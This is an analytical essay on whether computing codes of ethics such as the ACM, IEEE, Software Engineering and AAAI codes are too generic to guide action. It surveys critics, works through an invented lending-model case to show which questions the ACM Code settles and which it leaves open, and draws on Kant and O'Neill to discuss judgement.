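# Are professional codes of ethics too generic to guide action?

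## What is a professional code of ethics, and what is the complaint against it?

A professional code of ethics states the conduct a profession expects of its members. Physicians, lawyers, accountants and engineers all have them. The best-known code in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. Its intended readers include practitioners, who are people who design, build, test or maintain software or AI systems for a living.

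Critics complain that such codes are too generic. They say codes require practitioners to avoid harm, be fair and respect privacy, which hardly anyone disputes, but give no guidance when a real case becomes difficult. Whether the complaint is right depends on what a code is for and on what "generic" means, since people use the word in different senses.

### Professions and the purposes of their codes

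Michael Davis, a philosopher who sat on the task forces behind two of the computing codes, distinguishes a profession from an occupation. Members of a profession do the same kind of work for a living, but they have also voluntarily organised themselves to serve a moral ideal beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality already require. Buwert (2017), in *Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations*, adopts this definition and gives the example of a doctor who wilfully harms patients, whom the profession no longer regards as a doctor. A code is the written form of the profession's shared convention. Davis (1999), in *Writing a Code of Ethics*, describes it as a standard that everyone in the profession wants everyone else to follow, even if that means having to follow it too.

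Worries about generality are older than the codes themselves. Robert Baker, a philosopher writing in Davis's collection, describes how physicians used to bind themselves by oath. In 1807 the Medical Society of the State of New York had its entrants declare that they would practise "honestly, virtuously, and chastely", ideals that Baker considers far too general to provide much guidance. By then an alternative existed. In 1792 a quarrel among surgeons at the Manchester Infirmary had turned into a work stoppage during an epidemic, and the hospital's trustees asked the physician Thomas Percival to lead a committee that would draft rules against a repetition. Percival later published a general treatise of numbered duties, some of them quite detailed. Boston's physicians had a code on this pattern by 1808 and the American Medical Association adopted one in 1847. (Davis doubts that Percival's own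 book counts as a code, since no profession had adopted it.)

In medicine, at least, codes began partly as a remedy for vague oaths. Lawyers later complained that their own codes were vague too. *The Valentine's Card in the Operating Room*, a 1995 article on legal ethics, takes its title from a remark by the law professor Anthony Amsterdam, who said that the American Bar Association's canons were as useful to a lawyer in court as a Valentine's card to a heart surgeon in the operating room. Bar associations in the United States and Canada responded with increasingly detailed codes, parts of which now read like statutes.

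How much detail a code needs depends on its purpose. Frankel (1989), in *Professional codes*, distinguished three types. An aspirational code declares ideals to strive towards, an educational code helps members understand and interpret their work, and a regulatory code supplies rules the profession can use to monitor and discipline them. As Buwert explains, Frankel meant these as a continuum, and any one document is likely to contain all three. Sampford and Breakey, in *Ethics Codes*, similarly distinguish documents that list a profession's values from documents that give detailed guidance on concrete situations.

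Frankel also listed eight functions of a code. It can help a member weigh alternative courses of action, let the public know what to expect, bind members to the profession, raise its reputation, entrench its biases, deter misconduct, support a member who resists an employer, and settle disputes. Frankel thought that much criticism of codes is misplaced because critics ignore which function a code serves. Frankel has a point. A list of fine words may be good enough for reputation or solidarity, but it is poor at helping someone choose between two courses of action or at settling a dispute, and the complaint is about these two functions.

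It is hard to defend the computing codes against this complaint by saying they are merely aspirational. According to its preamble, the ACM Code (2018) is meant to inspire and guide conduct and to serve as a basis for remediation when someone violates it, so it fits all three of Frankel's types.

### How the main computing codes are built

ACM adopted the predecessor of its present Code in 1992. Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist who helped write it, recalls in Davis's collection that it replaced a "disciplinary code", which worked like criminal law. The 1992 code had twenty-four "imperatives" in four sections: general moral imperatives, more specific professional responsibilities, duties of leaders, and compliance. It also had guidelines, which explained the imperatives and added few rules.

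The 2018 revision kept this plan, with twenty-five principles in place of the twenty-four imperatives. A member's promise ("As an ACM member I will") became a statement about everyone in the field ("A computing professional should"). New principles cover security and systems that become part of society's infrastructure, and the guidelines now call for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. But the revision also made one fairly firm rule less specific. The 1992 Code told members to access computing resources only when authorised, and the 2018 wording adds "or when compelled by the public good". Applying the rule now takes judgement, which is the ability to see which principles bear on a case, and how heavily, where no rule settles it.

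The Software Engineering Code is structured differently. ACM and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) worked on it jointly from 1993 to 1999, and it appears online as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*. The short version has eight principles, each under a keyword such as Public, Product or Judgment. The full version repeats the principles and lists eighty numbered clauses under them. The preamble anticipates the complaint, warning that "without the details, the aspirations can become high-sounding but empty". It also warns that details without aspirations become legalistic and tedious.

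This layout makes it easy to follow one duty, the duty to the public, from a bare value down to a clause.

| Level | Wording in the Software Engineering Code | What a practitioner learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Public" | Whose interests to keep in mind |
| General principle | Software engineers "shall act consistently with the public interest" | That the public interest limits what they may do |
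| Numbered clause (1.03) | Approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets specifications and passes appropriate tests, and that it does not diminish quality of life or privacy or harm the environment | Which act is at stake, namely approval, and what to check before it |

A general principle names a value or a broad duty and leaves its application open, while a specific rule names the act it requires or forbids and the circumstances in which it applies. Clause 1.03 is close to a specific rule, but it leaves open which tests are "appropriate", and the heading above it qualifies all the duties it covers with "as appropriate". Presumably nobody takes the condition about privacy strictly, because it might then stop an engineer from approving almost any program that stores customer records.

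Gotterbarn gives two reasons why this code is more specific than ACM's. It has clauses where ACM has discursive guidelines, and it covers one occupation with a fairly well-defined practice, whereas ACM's covers a great many activities. He also credits the detail with some of the code's success, though he helped write the code and his example is a single anecdote. In it, the chief executive of a company with serious software problems sent the code round the departments, asked which of its standards they were following, and used the answers to clean house.

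IEEE, the much larger engineering body to which the Computer Society belongs, has its own one-page code, with ten provisions under three headings and no guidelines. It covers privacy, to which ACM devotes several paragraphs, with the words "to protect the privacy of others". A short code can still state a definite position. According to the encyclopedia entry *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, a 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one of IEEE's predecessors, made the interests of clients or employers the engineer's "first professional obligation". The present code reverses that priority by having members "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public.

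The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a code of ethics in January 2019, adapted from ACM's. The adaptation mostly replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional" and adds almost nothing specific to AI. One of the few substantive changes concerns personal information. ACM's code allows its use only for legitimate ends and without violating the rights of individuals and groups, while AAAI's requires only that the use comply with applicable laws and regulations. AAAI's requirement is weaker, though probably easier to apply, at least where a law exists.

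None of these four codes appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The Software Engineering Code still has its 1999 text, ACM's code dates from 2018 and AAAI's from 2019, and IEEE (2020) last revised its code in June of that year. Some older branches of engineering have acted more recently. The Chemical Engineer's *A New Code of Professional Conduct & Ethics* reported that the Institution of Chemical Engineers planned to launch a new code in November 2025, and ICE (2026), the British civil engineers' institution, overhauled its own in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI.

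### What "too generic" can mean

The charge that professional codes are too generic combines at least four complaints, and a change that resolves one can leave the others unresolved or even make them worse.

Some provisions are hard to apply because a word in them is open to interpretation. ACM explains harm as "negative consequences", especially significant and unjust ones, and two conscientious practitioners can disagree about whether a consequence is unjust without either of them misreading the Code. Kenneth Kipnis and Stephanie Feeney, who developed a code for American preschool teachers and describe the work in Davis's collection, met a simpler example. The profession agreed that teachers should respect family confidentiality, but when a parent without custody asks for confidential information about the child, the teacher has to know whether "family" includes that parent. A definition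 would settle it. Definitions help less when it is unclear what kind of demand a provision makes. *A conceptual analysis of ethics codes* points out that "standards" can mean the minimum expected of everyone or the ideal for which people should strive. When the Software Engineering Code requires products to meet "the highest professional standards possible", an engineer may well wonder whether software that is merely good breaches the Code.

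Clear wording does not resolve a conflict between two provisions. In Kipnis and Feeney's central example, a mother asks the staff not to let her four-year-old son nap, because when he naps he stays up until ten and she has to work in the morning. The boy seems to need the nap. Everyone involved understands what "respect parents" and "look after the child" mean, but Kipnis and Feeney argue that the profession lacks a rule for which takes priority. Their code supplies one by giving the principle against harming children precedence over everything else in the code.

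Buwert compared the codes of fourteen design organisations and found confidentiality in all fourteen, but human rights and unfair discrimination in only six. Buwert notes that these counts don't show a designer which principle should prevail when they conflict. The computing codes do put the public good first, which helps when the public's interest conflicts with an employer's. It helps much less when the conflict is within the public good, such as between one person's privacy and another's safety. A vague term or a missing ranking can leave a code underdetermined, meaning that its provisions are compatible with two or more conflicting actions in the same case.

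Some critics want more than clear, ranked provisions; they want a decision procedure, a series of steps that yields an answer for any case without further judgement. Even the preschool code is not such a procedure, because the teachers still have to judge whether keeping the boy awake would harm him. According to its preamble, the 2018 ACM Code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" but a basis for ethical decision-making, and a practitioner may find that several principles apply to an issue, some more relevant than others. The IEEE Computer Society's 1999 code already had the phrase "not a simple ethical algorithm", and AAAI adopted ACM's sentence unchanged.

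Critics and defenders can both cite that sentence. Critics can read it as an admission that the Code fails to help just when someone needs it. Gotterbarn, who chaired the drafting of both the 1999 and the 2018 texts, used nearly the same words in the announcement by ACM (2018) to explain what the Code is for, rather than to concede a weakness. The sentence cannot settle the dispute because it only rules out a mechanical procedure, and a code can guide people well or badly without being one.

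A code may also fail to cover a situation that its drafters never met, and this is likely to happen sooner the more narrowly it names acts and circumstances. Kipnis and Feeney checked every problem that teachers had sent them against their provisions, so that the code covered the whole collection as it stood in 1988. New problems kept arriving, and by 1999 the association had revised the code twice to address them.

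Drafters sometimes keep a provision general on purpose, to avoid gaps. Gotterbarn recalls that ACM's provision on discrimination originally listed a few forbidden grounds, and that various interest groups each wanted to add their own. The drafters moved the list into the guideline and left the provision as "Be fair and take action not to discriminate", so that it would cover every kind of discrimination, including kinds that nobody had listed. Critics who object to vague terms and critics who object to gaps may therefore want opposite changes to the same provision.

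The complaint that nobody enforces codes is separate from the complaint that they are too generic. ACM has a committee that interprets its Code and hears complaints under it, and AAAI can suspend or expel members, but how often they use these powers has no bearing on whether their provisions are clear. A very specific rule can go unenforced, and a committee can punish people under a vague rule, though somewhat unfairly, since they had no good way of knowing what it prohibited. Stricter enforcement also doesn't help a practitioner who wants to comply but cannot work out from the code how to do so.

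## Where does the ACM Code stop giving answers?

### The critics' argument

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, turn the complaint about generic codes into a philosophical argument, with the ACM Code as one of their examples. They mostly leave aside whether developers who read a code behave better. Their claim is that a code of values could not guide a developer through a hard case even if the developer took it seriously. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

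1. Codes consist largely of values that hardly anyone disputes, such as human dignity, privacy and transparency, and these do not determine what to do in a particular case.
2. In real software the values pull against each other, so a developer usually cannot honour all of them fully.
3. Codes list the values without ranking them for the case at hand.
4. Developers need guidance mainly when the values pull apart. If one design serves them all, the choice is easy anyway.
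5. Therefore codes fail to guide developers in the very cases where they would consult one.

Gogoll and colleagues limit this to decisions that developers control. In their view, politicians and managers decide whether anyone should build a nursing robot, while the developer decides how its camera stores pictures.

They explain the conflict between values with a graph on which each point is a possible product design. One axis measures how far the design falls short on privacy and the other how far it falls short on transparency, so the best designs lie near the corner where both shortfalls are zero. A developer who cares about both values will discard a design if another does at least as well on both and better on one. The remaining designs form what economists call the efficiency frontier, along which any gain in privacy means some loss of transparency. A code that lists both values gives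 the developer a reason to choose a design on the frontier, but no reason to prefer one of those designs to another.

The right balance between transparency and privacy also depends on what the product is for. Gogoll and colleagues give the example of an app that tracks people's location. We might agree that professional athletes should give up some privacy to an anti-doping agency, but be appalled if a navigation app tracked ordinary drivers in the same way. The example is a little confusing because "transparency" here seems to mean that the user is visible to others, whereas in the ACM Code it mostly means that professionals are open about their systems. A navigation app could be fully transparent in the Code's sense without tracking anyone.

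Their nursing robot is a clearer example. Its camera lets it detect a fall, which helps an old person keep living alone, but the camera may also film that person undressed. Blurring the images reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how much to blur.

Gogoll and colleagues therefore predict that developers will react in four ways. They will cherry-pick, choosing whichever value is easiest to implement or supports what they already wanted to do. They will become indifferent, because a code that can justify contradictory actions seems to leave the decision to practical constraints. They will consider ethics only afterwards, checking a finished product against the values, because they have no instructions for building in a value like privacy during development. And they will rely on gut feeling, which may have worked in familiar cases but is a poor guide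 in new ones. Gogoll and colleagues base these predictions on the nature of values and on general research on motivated reasoning and mental short-cuts, and did not observe developers using a code. They conclude that development teams should deliberate about each case themselves.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) make a similar but milder criticism in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. They think principles are a useful starting point and a reasonable checklist, for professional bodies among others. But nearly everyone can agree to a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to so little. People also mean different things by the same word, a problem that ranking the values would not solve. Everyone favours fairness, for example, but there are deep political disagreements about what it is.

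More specific principles have their own problems, as Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledge. A commitment not to develop technology for autonomous weapons guides action, and outsiders can hold a company to it, but it is relevant to only one sector and many people reject it. A specific principle can also go wrong by ignoring a conflict with other goals. A committee of the UK House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can generate a full explanation of its decisions. Taken literally, that would keep a program that can't do so out of hospitals, even if it diagnosed an illness more accurately than doctors and saved lives.

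Whittlestone and colleagues prefer to study the "tensions" between values directly, and distinguish two kinds. In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without giving up some of the other. A practical tension comes from the present state of technology or society, and further research might ease it. People facing one can use the technology now and accept the trade-off, or wait and look for something better. Whittlestone and colleagues consider four tensions most important, including the one between making predictions more accurate and treating people fairly and equally.

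Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is much harsher, calling AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Only "meaningless" is about generic wording. "Isolated" refers to an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" to the lack of penalties. Munn builds on the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that such principles offer few specific recommendations, and explains how companies benefit from the vagueness. A company need not even pick a convenient value from the list, because it can define "justice" or "beneficence" to fit the product features and business goals it has already chosen. Munn notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. These examples come from general statements about AI rather than from the ACM Code, so whether the charge applies to the Code depends on how its own provisions are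 worded.

Nursing has had a similar dispute for years. In *Is the 2008 NMC Code ethical?*, Pattison and Wainwright (2010) argued that the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council was misguided in calling its code a code of ethics, and that the code fell short in many respects.

In *The metaethics of nursing codes of ethics and conduct*, Snelling (2016) traces the problems in the council's next code to its mixture of ethics rules and conduct rules. Ethics rules describe a good nurse and leave room for disagreement, and a nurse who falls short of them faces only disapproval. Conduct rules describe a "just-good-enough" nurse, and breaking one can lead to an official sanction. Snelling compares the good neighbour, who keeps an eye on your washing when it looks like rain, with the lawful neighbour, who only keeps to the boundary and avoids being a nuisance. Both are worth describing, but problems arise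 when a regulator tries to enforce the first description. If a conduct code requires kindness, a disciplinary panel has to work out why kindness was absent, and Snelling finds at least five possible explanations. The ACM Code also combines both kinds of rule because it is both aspirational and regulatory.

The ACM Code contains a coarse ranking of its values, although critics claim that codes do not rank them. Gogoll and colleagues quote the preamble to show that it leaves conflicts between principles to "thoughtful consideration", but they omit the words that follow, "understanding that the public good is the paramount consideration". ACM's drafters had also explained, when they published their third draft, that the public good carries more weight when principles conflict. Provision 1.1 contains another ranking, for conflicts between groups of people.

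### A constructed case: the lending model

This case and its figures are invented. A software firm has built a credit model for a client bank. The bank's customers fall into two groups, A and B, each with 10,000 applicants a year who would repay a loan. Loan officers now decide by hand, and they wrongly refuse 15 per cent of these applicants in both groups. In tests, the new model wrongly refuses 6 per cent in group A and 12 per cent in group B. The team expects that six weeks of retraining would bring the rate to 8 per cent in both. The manager wants to launch now and not tell the bank about the gap. The practitioner who ran the tests has to decide what to do.

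To keep the arithmetic simple, the case leaves out loans the bank wrongly grants, treats the error rates as known, and assumes that applications arrive evenly through the year.

The loan officers refuse 3,000 creditworthy people a year. The present model would refuse 1,800 (600 in group A and 1,200 in group B), and the retrained model would refuse 1,600 (800 in each group). But during the six-week wait, the loan officers would continue to make the decisions and would refuse about 346 creditworthy people (3,000 × 6/52), while the present model would refuse about 208 (1,800 × 6/52). The delay would therefore deny loans to about 138 more creditworthy people, a quarter of them in group B.

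Besides the manager's option and the obvious alternative of waiting, a third option is to launch now and swap in the retrained model when it is ready.

| Option | Wrongful refusals in group A, first year | Wrongful refusals in group B, first year | Total, first year | Total, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the loan officers | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Launch now and never retrain | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
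| Wait six weeks, then launch the retrained model | 881 | 881 | 1,762 | 1,600 |
| Launch now, replace the model after six weeks | 777 | 846 | 1,623 | 1,600 |

In the first year, waiting is only slightly better in total than launching and never retraining, and it would be worse if the retraining overran by about ten days. For group B, waiting is better by a much wider margin, and it would still be better if the delay lasted more than half a year.

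Launching now and replacing the model later leads to fewer refusals in both groups than waiting does. If the number of refusals were all that mattered, nobody would choose to wait.

### What the provisions settle

The Code rules out hiding the gap from the bank. Under provision 1.3, a computing professional should be open with the appropriate parties about a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems. The bank seems clearly to be an appropriate party, since it is buying the model and will refuse people based on it. Wrongly refusing one group twice as often as the other is clearly a relevant limitation. Provision 2.5 adds a responsibility to give clients objective and credible evaluations, and a duty to report any issue that might result in major risk. The reporting duty is worded with "must", which the drafters used sparingly. By ACM's own count, the third draft contained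 three musts and 76 shoulds, and the reporting duty was not yet among the three.

The manager might argue that Provision 1.7, on confidentiality, weighs against these provisions. It protects trade secrets, client data and business strategies, and could reasonably cover unpublished test results. But the results belong to the firm, which is free to share them with its client. Confidentiality may restrain a practitioner who wants to act alone, but it gives the manager no reason to withhold information about the product from the client.

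The manager could also appeal to provision 2.3, which requires professionals to follow the law and their organisation's policies and procedures. An instruction to conceal a fault is hardly a policy. Even if the firm had made it a written policy, under 2.3 professionals may break a rule when they have a compelling ethical justification, and should challenge rules they judge unethical.

So the practitioner has at least one clear answer, which is that the test report has to give the error rate for each group, and they should not put their name to a version that leaves the rates out. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, written from ACM's side, quotes a young programmer's reaction to the Code: "Now I know what to tell my boss". This is a single comment chosen by a supporter of the Code, but it describes this use of the Code fairly well. The practitioner may well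 have known already that hiding the gap was wrong, and the Code gives them something to point to.

The Code also almost settles that the firm should retrain the model. The retrained model would wrongly refuse 200 more people a year in group A than the present one does, and 400 fewer in group B. When groups' interests conflict, as they do here, provision 1.1 gives priority to "those less advantaged". The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, that they were following the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. If group B is the poorer group, provision 1.1 favours retraining. The net drop of 200 wrongful refusals a year also favours it, as does the duty in provision 1.4 to be fair and take action not to discriminate.

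If group A is the poorer one, provisions 1.1 and 1.4 conflict. Retraining would then even out the error rates but deny loans to 200 people in the poorer group each year, so 1.1 would count against it and 1.4 in favour. The conflict would disappear if group B counted as "less advantaged" simply because the model treats it worse. The wording allows that reading, but it doesn't fit well with Rawls, whose worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in society generally.

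Provision 1.4 holds that even careful decision processes should offer "some avenue for redress of grievances", so people whom the bank refuses need a way to appeal. Provision 2.5 calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. For the lending model, this means checking both groups' error rates after launch. This is difficult because a bank does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The checks also require data on who belongs to which group, but provision 1.6 limits personal information to the minimum necessary.

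Provision 2.3 could settle more than this in some countries. It normally requires the practitioner to respect the law, so if a country's lending law forbids a gap of this size, the present model cannot go into use there. The answer would then come from the law that the Code requires the practitioner to respect.

### What the provisions leave open

Suppose the manager tells the bank and agrees to the retraining, and no law decides the matter. The firm still has to choose between running the current model for the six weeks and leaving the loan officers in charge.

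One practitioner could argue for launching under provision 1.2, which says professionals should ensure that "all harm is minimized". Launching now would spare about 138 people a wrongful refusal, including about 35 in group B, and both groups would do better than they do today. A colleague could argue for waiting under 1.4. The bank currently makes the same proportion of mistakes with both groups. The model would introduce a difference, and the guideline to 1.4 warns that technology may "cause new, or enhance existing, inequities". The model would also refuse some people in group B whom a loan officer would have approved, and it may be little comfort to them that their group as a whole is better off.

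The two disagree about whether 1.4 is one consideration among several or a limit on what professionals may do in pursuit of good results. On the first reading, 138 loans may justify a few weeks of unequal error rates, while on the second the number of loans is irrelevant. The Code offers some support for each reading. Its guideline calls prejudicial discrimination "an explicit violation", which sounds like a limit. Yet ACM's drafters chose "should" over "must" for most provisions so that one principle could yield to another. They explained that if they had written "must", a professional caught between two principles would violate the Code whatever they did, even when their choice was ethically justified.

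Giving priority to the public good does not settle the case, because the public good includes both fewer wrongful refusals and equal treatment. The distinction in 1.2 between intended and unintended harm does not settle it either, because nobody on the team wants the extra refusals in group B, but everyone foresees them after the tests. The case is a dilemma because either choice is in tension with at least one provision.

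Part of the uncertainty is about facts rather than values. If the firm launches now, the pressure to finish the retraining may disappear, and a manager who wanted to hide the gap is not an obvious person to trust to close it. Suppose that waiting guarantees the retraining and launching now only makes it probable. Launching now then produces fewer expected wrongful refusals over the first year if the chance that the retraining follows on time is above about 22 per cent. For group B alone, the chance has to be above about 90 per cent, because its members lose so much if the retraining never happens. A practitioner who wants to give priority to group B therefore needs to be very sure that the manager will follow through, and no code, however specific, could tell them that.

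The duty to disclose improves the choice a little because it involves the bank. The bank might decline the model for now, or it might use the model and have its loan officers review the applicants it rejects, which could reduce the errors in both groups. The booklet in which ACM published the Code recommends using the principles this way, as "springboards to different alternatives". Whittlestone and colleagues would call the tension at least partly practical, meaning that some ingenuity can relieve it. For the rest, they recommend extensive public engagement, which a development team can hardly organise within six weeks.

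ACM's own ethicists met much the same difficulty. One fictional case in the booklet concerns Blocker Plus, an internet filter for schools and libraries that learned from its users' feedback. Activists gave it misleading feedback, and it began to block pages about gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination and climate change. The analysis cites the provisions on harm, discrimination and machine learning and concludes that the makers "must correct these issues". It does not address whether the faulty filter should stay in service while they do so, the same question the lending firm faces about its six weeks.

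The Code also doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Retraining is unlikely to produce exactly 8 per cent in both. Most people would presumably accept 7.5 and 8.5, and many would object to 6 and 12, but provision 1.4 contains no figure and no method for finding one. It is also unclear whether the gap counts as "prejudicial discrimination". An unintended statistical difference may not count if the phrase means discrimination that arises from prejudice, but it probably does if the phrase means discrimination that damages people's interests.

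This leaves room for the manoeuvre that Munn describes. The manager could report that the model wrongly refuses group B twice as often as group A, or that it approves 94 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 88 in group B. Both statements are true, but the second sounds much milder. The manager could even define a fair model as one that improves on the loan officers for every group. Nothing in 1.4 excludes that definition, and the present model would meet it. The disclosure duty limits the damage, since the bank would see the underlying figures and could apply its own definition.

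Now suppose the manager refuses to tell the bank. The first steps are reasonably clear. Provision 4.1 suggests raising the concern with the person who seems to be violating the Code, when that is reasonable, and if this fails, the practitioner can go to the manager's superiors. If leaders do not act to reduce the risk, provision 1.2 says it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. It also says that a professional should first assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided" reporting can itself do harm. It does not indicate how serious the harm must be to justify reporting, or how long to wait for an answer from inside the firm.

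The Code also leaves unclear who should hear about it. Under provision 1.3, professionals should make full disclosure to "the appropriate parties", which surely include the bank, but should not speak on behalf of an organisation without authorisation. Provision 1.7 allows them to break confidentiality when they have evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's regulations or the Code, but only to tell "appropriate authorities". The Code defines neither phrase, and a bank that buys software is a customer rather than an authority like a financial regulator. Careful readers could therefore disagree, some taking 1.3 as a reason to ring the bank and others taking 1.7 as a reason not to.

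### How much of the argument survives

No provision of the ACM Code justifies hiding the test results, not even confidentiality, the most promising one. Gogoll and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a code with so many values can easily justify any possible action. The Code also settles the conflict between two legitimate reasons, loyalty to an employer and the bank's claim to know what it is buying, although they describe codes as "rather useless" once a developer has to weigh such reasons against each other. Conflicts of this kind are probably more common at work than choices between two points on a frontier.

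Other cases in the ACM booklet also end in definite verdicts. In one, a team leader shouts at colleagues and removes names from papers as a punishment, but only women's names. The analysis finds that he violated several provisions and concludes that the manager must confront him. In another, a researcher wants to publish the source code of a tool that links genetic records, diagnoses and social media posts, so that others can check it for bugs. The analysis advises against a public release, because outsiders might use the tool to identify patients, and suggests a review under restricted terms. The researcher had a good aim and the Code supports peer review, so provisions really did conflict here, but the conflict was easier to resolve because a restricted review could allow others to check the code while protecting patients.

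ACM wrote these cases to illustrate its own Code and presumably chose ones that the Code handles well, so the lack of an answer about the faulty filter is stronger evidence of the Code's limits. Snelling's distinction explains part of the pattern. A provision that sets a minimum, such as not misleading a client or not taking away a colleague's credit, works like a conduct rule and usually gives an answer. But when a provision describes what a good professional cares about, such as minimising harm or being fair, the practitioner may have to choose between two ways of being good.

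The critics are right about those choices. ACM announced the Code as a translation of broad principles into "concrete statements about professional conduct", which fairly describes the disclosure duties but nothing that bears on the launch date. The drafters went further in Communications of the ACM, claiming that the right conduct for specific technologies is "derivable from the general principles". Gogoll and colleagues hold that such derivations are impossible. In the lending case, the practitioner can derive what to examine and report, as the drafters claim, but the firm cannot derive what to do next. The drafters' own example fits this division. They derive from provision 2.5 that people working in AI should analyse the future impact of their systems, but that duty leaves open what they should do with the results.

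During the revision, ACM members asked for clear definitions of "harm" and "public good" to make the Code easier to apply. The drafters refused, arguing that social values change and that professionals who keep up their skill in ethical reflection will be able to understand such fluid terms. The second reason is not very convincing, because two skilled professionals can easily disagree about the launch decision. But a definition of harm would not have settled their disagreement, since they already agree that a wrongful refusal is a harm and can agree on how many there will be. They disagree about whether it is acceptable to treat groups unequally for six weeks if that means fewer refusals. To settle this, the Code would need a rule that ranks fairness against the reduction of harm, or a maximum gap between groups, and a single figure seems unlikely to suit lending, medical diagnosis and internet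 filters alike.

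## Does guidance require a decision procedure?

The ACM drafters turned down the request to define "harm" and "public good", saying that such definitions would make the Code "much more like an algorithm". Many philosophers also distrust algorithms in ethics, but not all of their arguments are arguments against clearer wording.

### Rules for applying rules

The classic argument against a complete set of rules comes from Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. To use a rule, a person has to see whether the case falls under it. A second rule for deciding that would also be general, so the person would have to see whether the case falls under it too, and a third rule would raise the same problem. At some point the person must recognise that a rule applies without using another rule to decide. Kant calls this ability judgement, a "peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught".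 A physician or a judge may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them.

*The Power of Example* (O'Neill, 1986) applies Kant's argument, which was about logic in general, to ethics and extends it to examples. A set of worked cases can't settle what the rules leave open, because no earlier case matches a new one in every respect, and someone still has to decide which features matter. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement and compared them to a "go-cart", which O'Neill explains was a frame that held up children learning to walk. But he also thought examples could do harm by getting people used to treating principles as formulas.

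O'Neill argues that algorithms work only in formal settings, above all mathematics, where the practice itself fixes what counts as following the rule. This answers programmers who may object that computers apply rules without any judgement. In the lending-model case, a program can calculate the gap between the two groups because somebody has already decided who counts as creditworthy and who belongs to which group.

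I think few people would now dispute Kant's argument as far as it goes.

The point that all rules take some judgement to apply does not distinguish "be fair" from "allow a gap of no more than two percentage points", although the second leaves far less to the person applying it. A critic can accept that some judgement always remains and still want a code that leaves less of it. Gogoll and colleagues, who recommend deliberation rather than more rules, are critics of this kind.

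### How a principle can guide without dictating

O'Neill accepts that a principle never determines a single act. There are many ways to keep a promise or help someone, and even a fairly specific principle leaves the details open. Her later article, *Practical Principles & Practical Judgment* (2001), says that principles are not "algorithms for living". They set broad requirements, and people have to work out a response that meets them.

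Principles guide action mainly in combination. A review of O'Neill's collected essays, *From Principles to Practice*, cites her example of a shopper deciding whether to buy margarine. The shopper considers the price and what their spouse likes to eat, and takes for granted that one does not steal the margarine or assault the shopkeeper. No single consideration determines the purchase, but together they leave few options. Someone breaking bad news is similarly constrained by the need to be honest, avoid crushing the listener, and speak plainly enough to be understood.

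In *'What Ought We Do?' And Other Questions*, a lecture on Kant and human rights, O'Neill (2020) responds to the complaint that principles are "too abstract" by arguing that their openness is indispensable. A single act can satisfy several principles because each allows many acts; if each prescribed one exact act, two principles would hardly ever agree. In the lending-model case, the duty to tell the bank about the error rates leaves the form of the report open, so the practitioner can give the rates for each group without handing over anyone's personal records. A stricter rule about the form might have made disclosure conflict needlessly with privacy.

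This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a general principle gives no guidance. It helps less with the critics' main argument, which concerns cases where no available act satisfies every principle. O'Neill mentions such conflicts in the lecture but sets them aside. Her 1986 article discusses one, Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre told it to show that we cannot leave our decisions to a code. O'Neill seems right to point out that the young man faces a dilemma only because he sees the force of both principles, but her point doesn't help him decide.

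O'Neill also thinks that much writing on ethics starts too late, with a case that somebody has already described. In life, people first have to notice that there is a decision to make and then find a fair description of it. A relative who does all the caring in a family may be showing devotion, or the family may be exploiting her. The lending team could likewise say its test results show that the model beats the loan officers or that it turns away group B. For this stage, O'Neill recommends strategies such as listening to the other side's reasons, asking who benefits, and trying to think from everyone else's standpoint. Principles can serve as questions here ("Has anyone been harmed?"), and broad wording helps because a narrow question might miss the problem. She warns against treating any finite, ordered list of principles as complete, since people would then stop looking for anything not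 on it.

### Standards and procedures

Philosophers distinguish a standard of right action, which states what makes an action right, from a procedure for finding out which action that is. For example, the simplest version of utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In theory, this standard ranks every option in every case, but O'Neill argues that nobody can list all their options, foresee the consequences of each, and compare the well-being of everyone affected. Whitbeck (2004), in *Investigating Professional Responsibility*, similarly points out that the utilitarian Richard Brandt held that people should follow whichever rules have the best long-run results, but did not list those rules. Whitbeck concludes that it is a mistake to read utilitarians of either kind as offering directions for handling concrete problems.

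A standard can be useful without a procedure. Chess players have no method that always produces checkmate, but knowing what checkmate is guides every game they play. A defender can say that a code likewise gives practitioners an aim and leaves them to find the means. Whitbeck's account of professional duties supports this. It distinguishes obligations, which usually specify acts that someone must or must not do, from responsibilities, which require them to achieve an end, such as a safe bridge or a healthy patient. Professionals have to work out in each case which acts will achieve that end, so a code that listed only acts would leave out their most important duties.

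This defence may fail in a dilemma, because the standard itself may be incomplete. The practitioner in the lending-model case knew the numbers but not how to weigh them against equal treatment. Similarly, a better procedure would not help a chess player who knew all the moves but not what counts as winning.

### Could any list of principles be complete?

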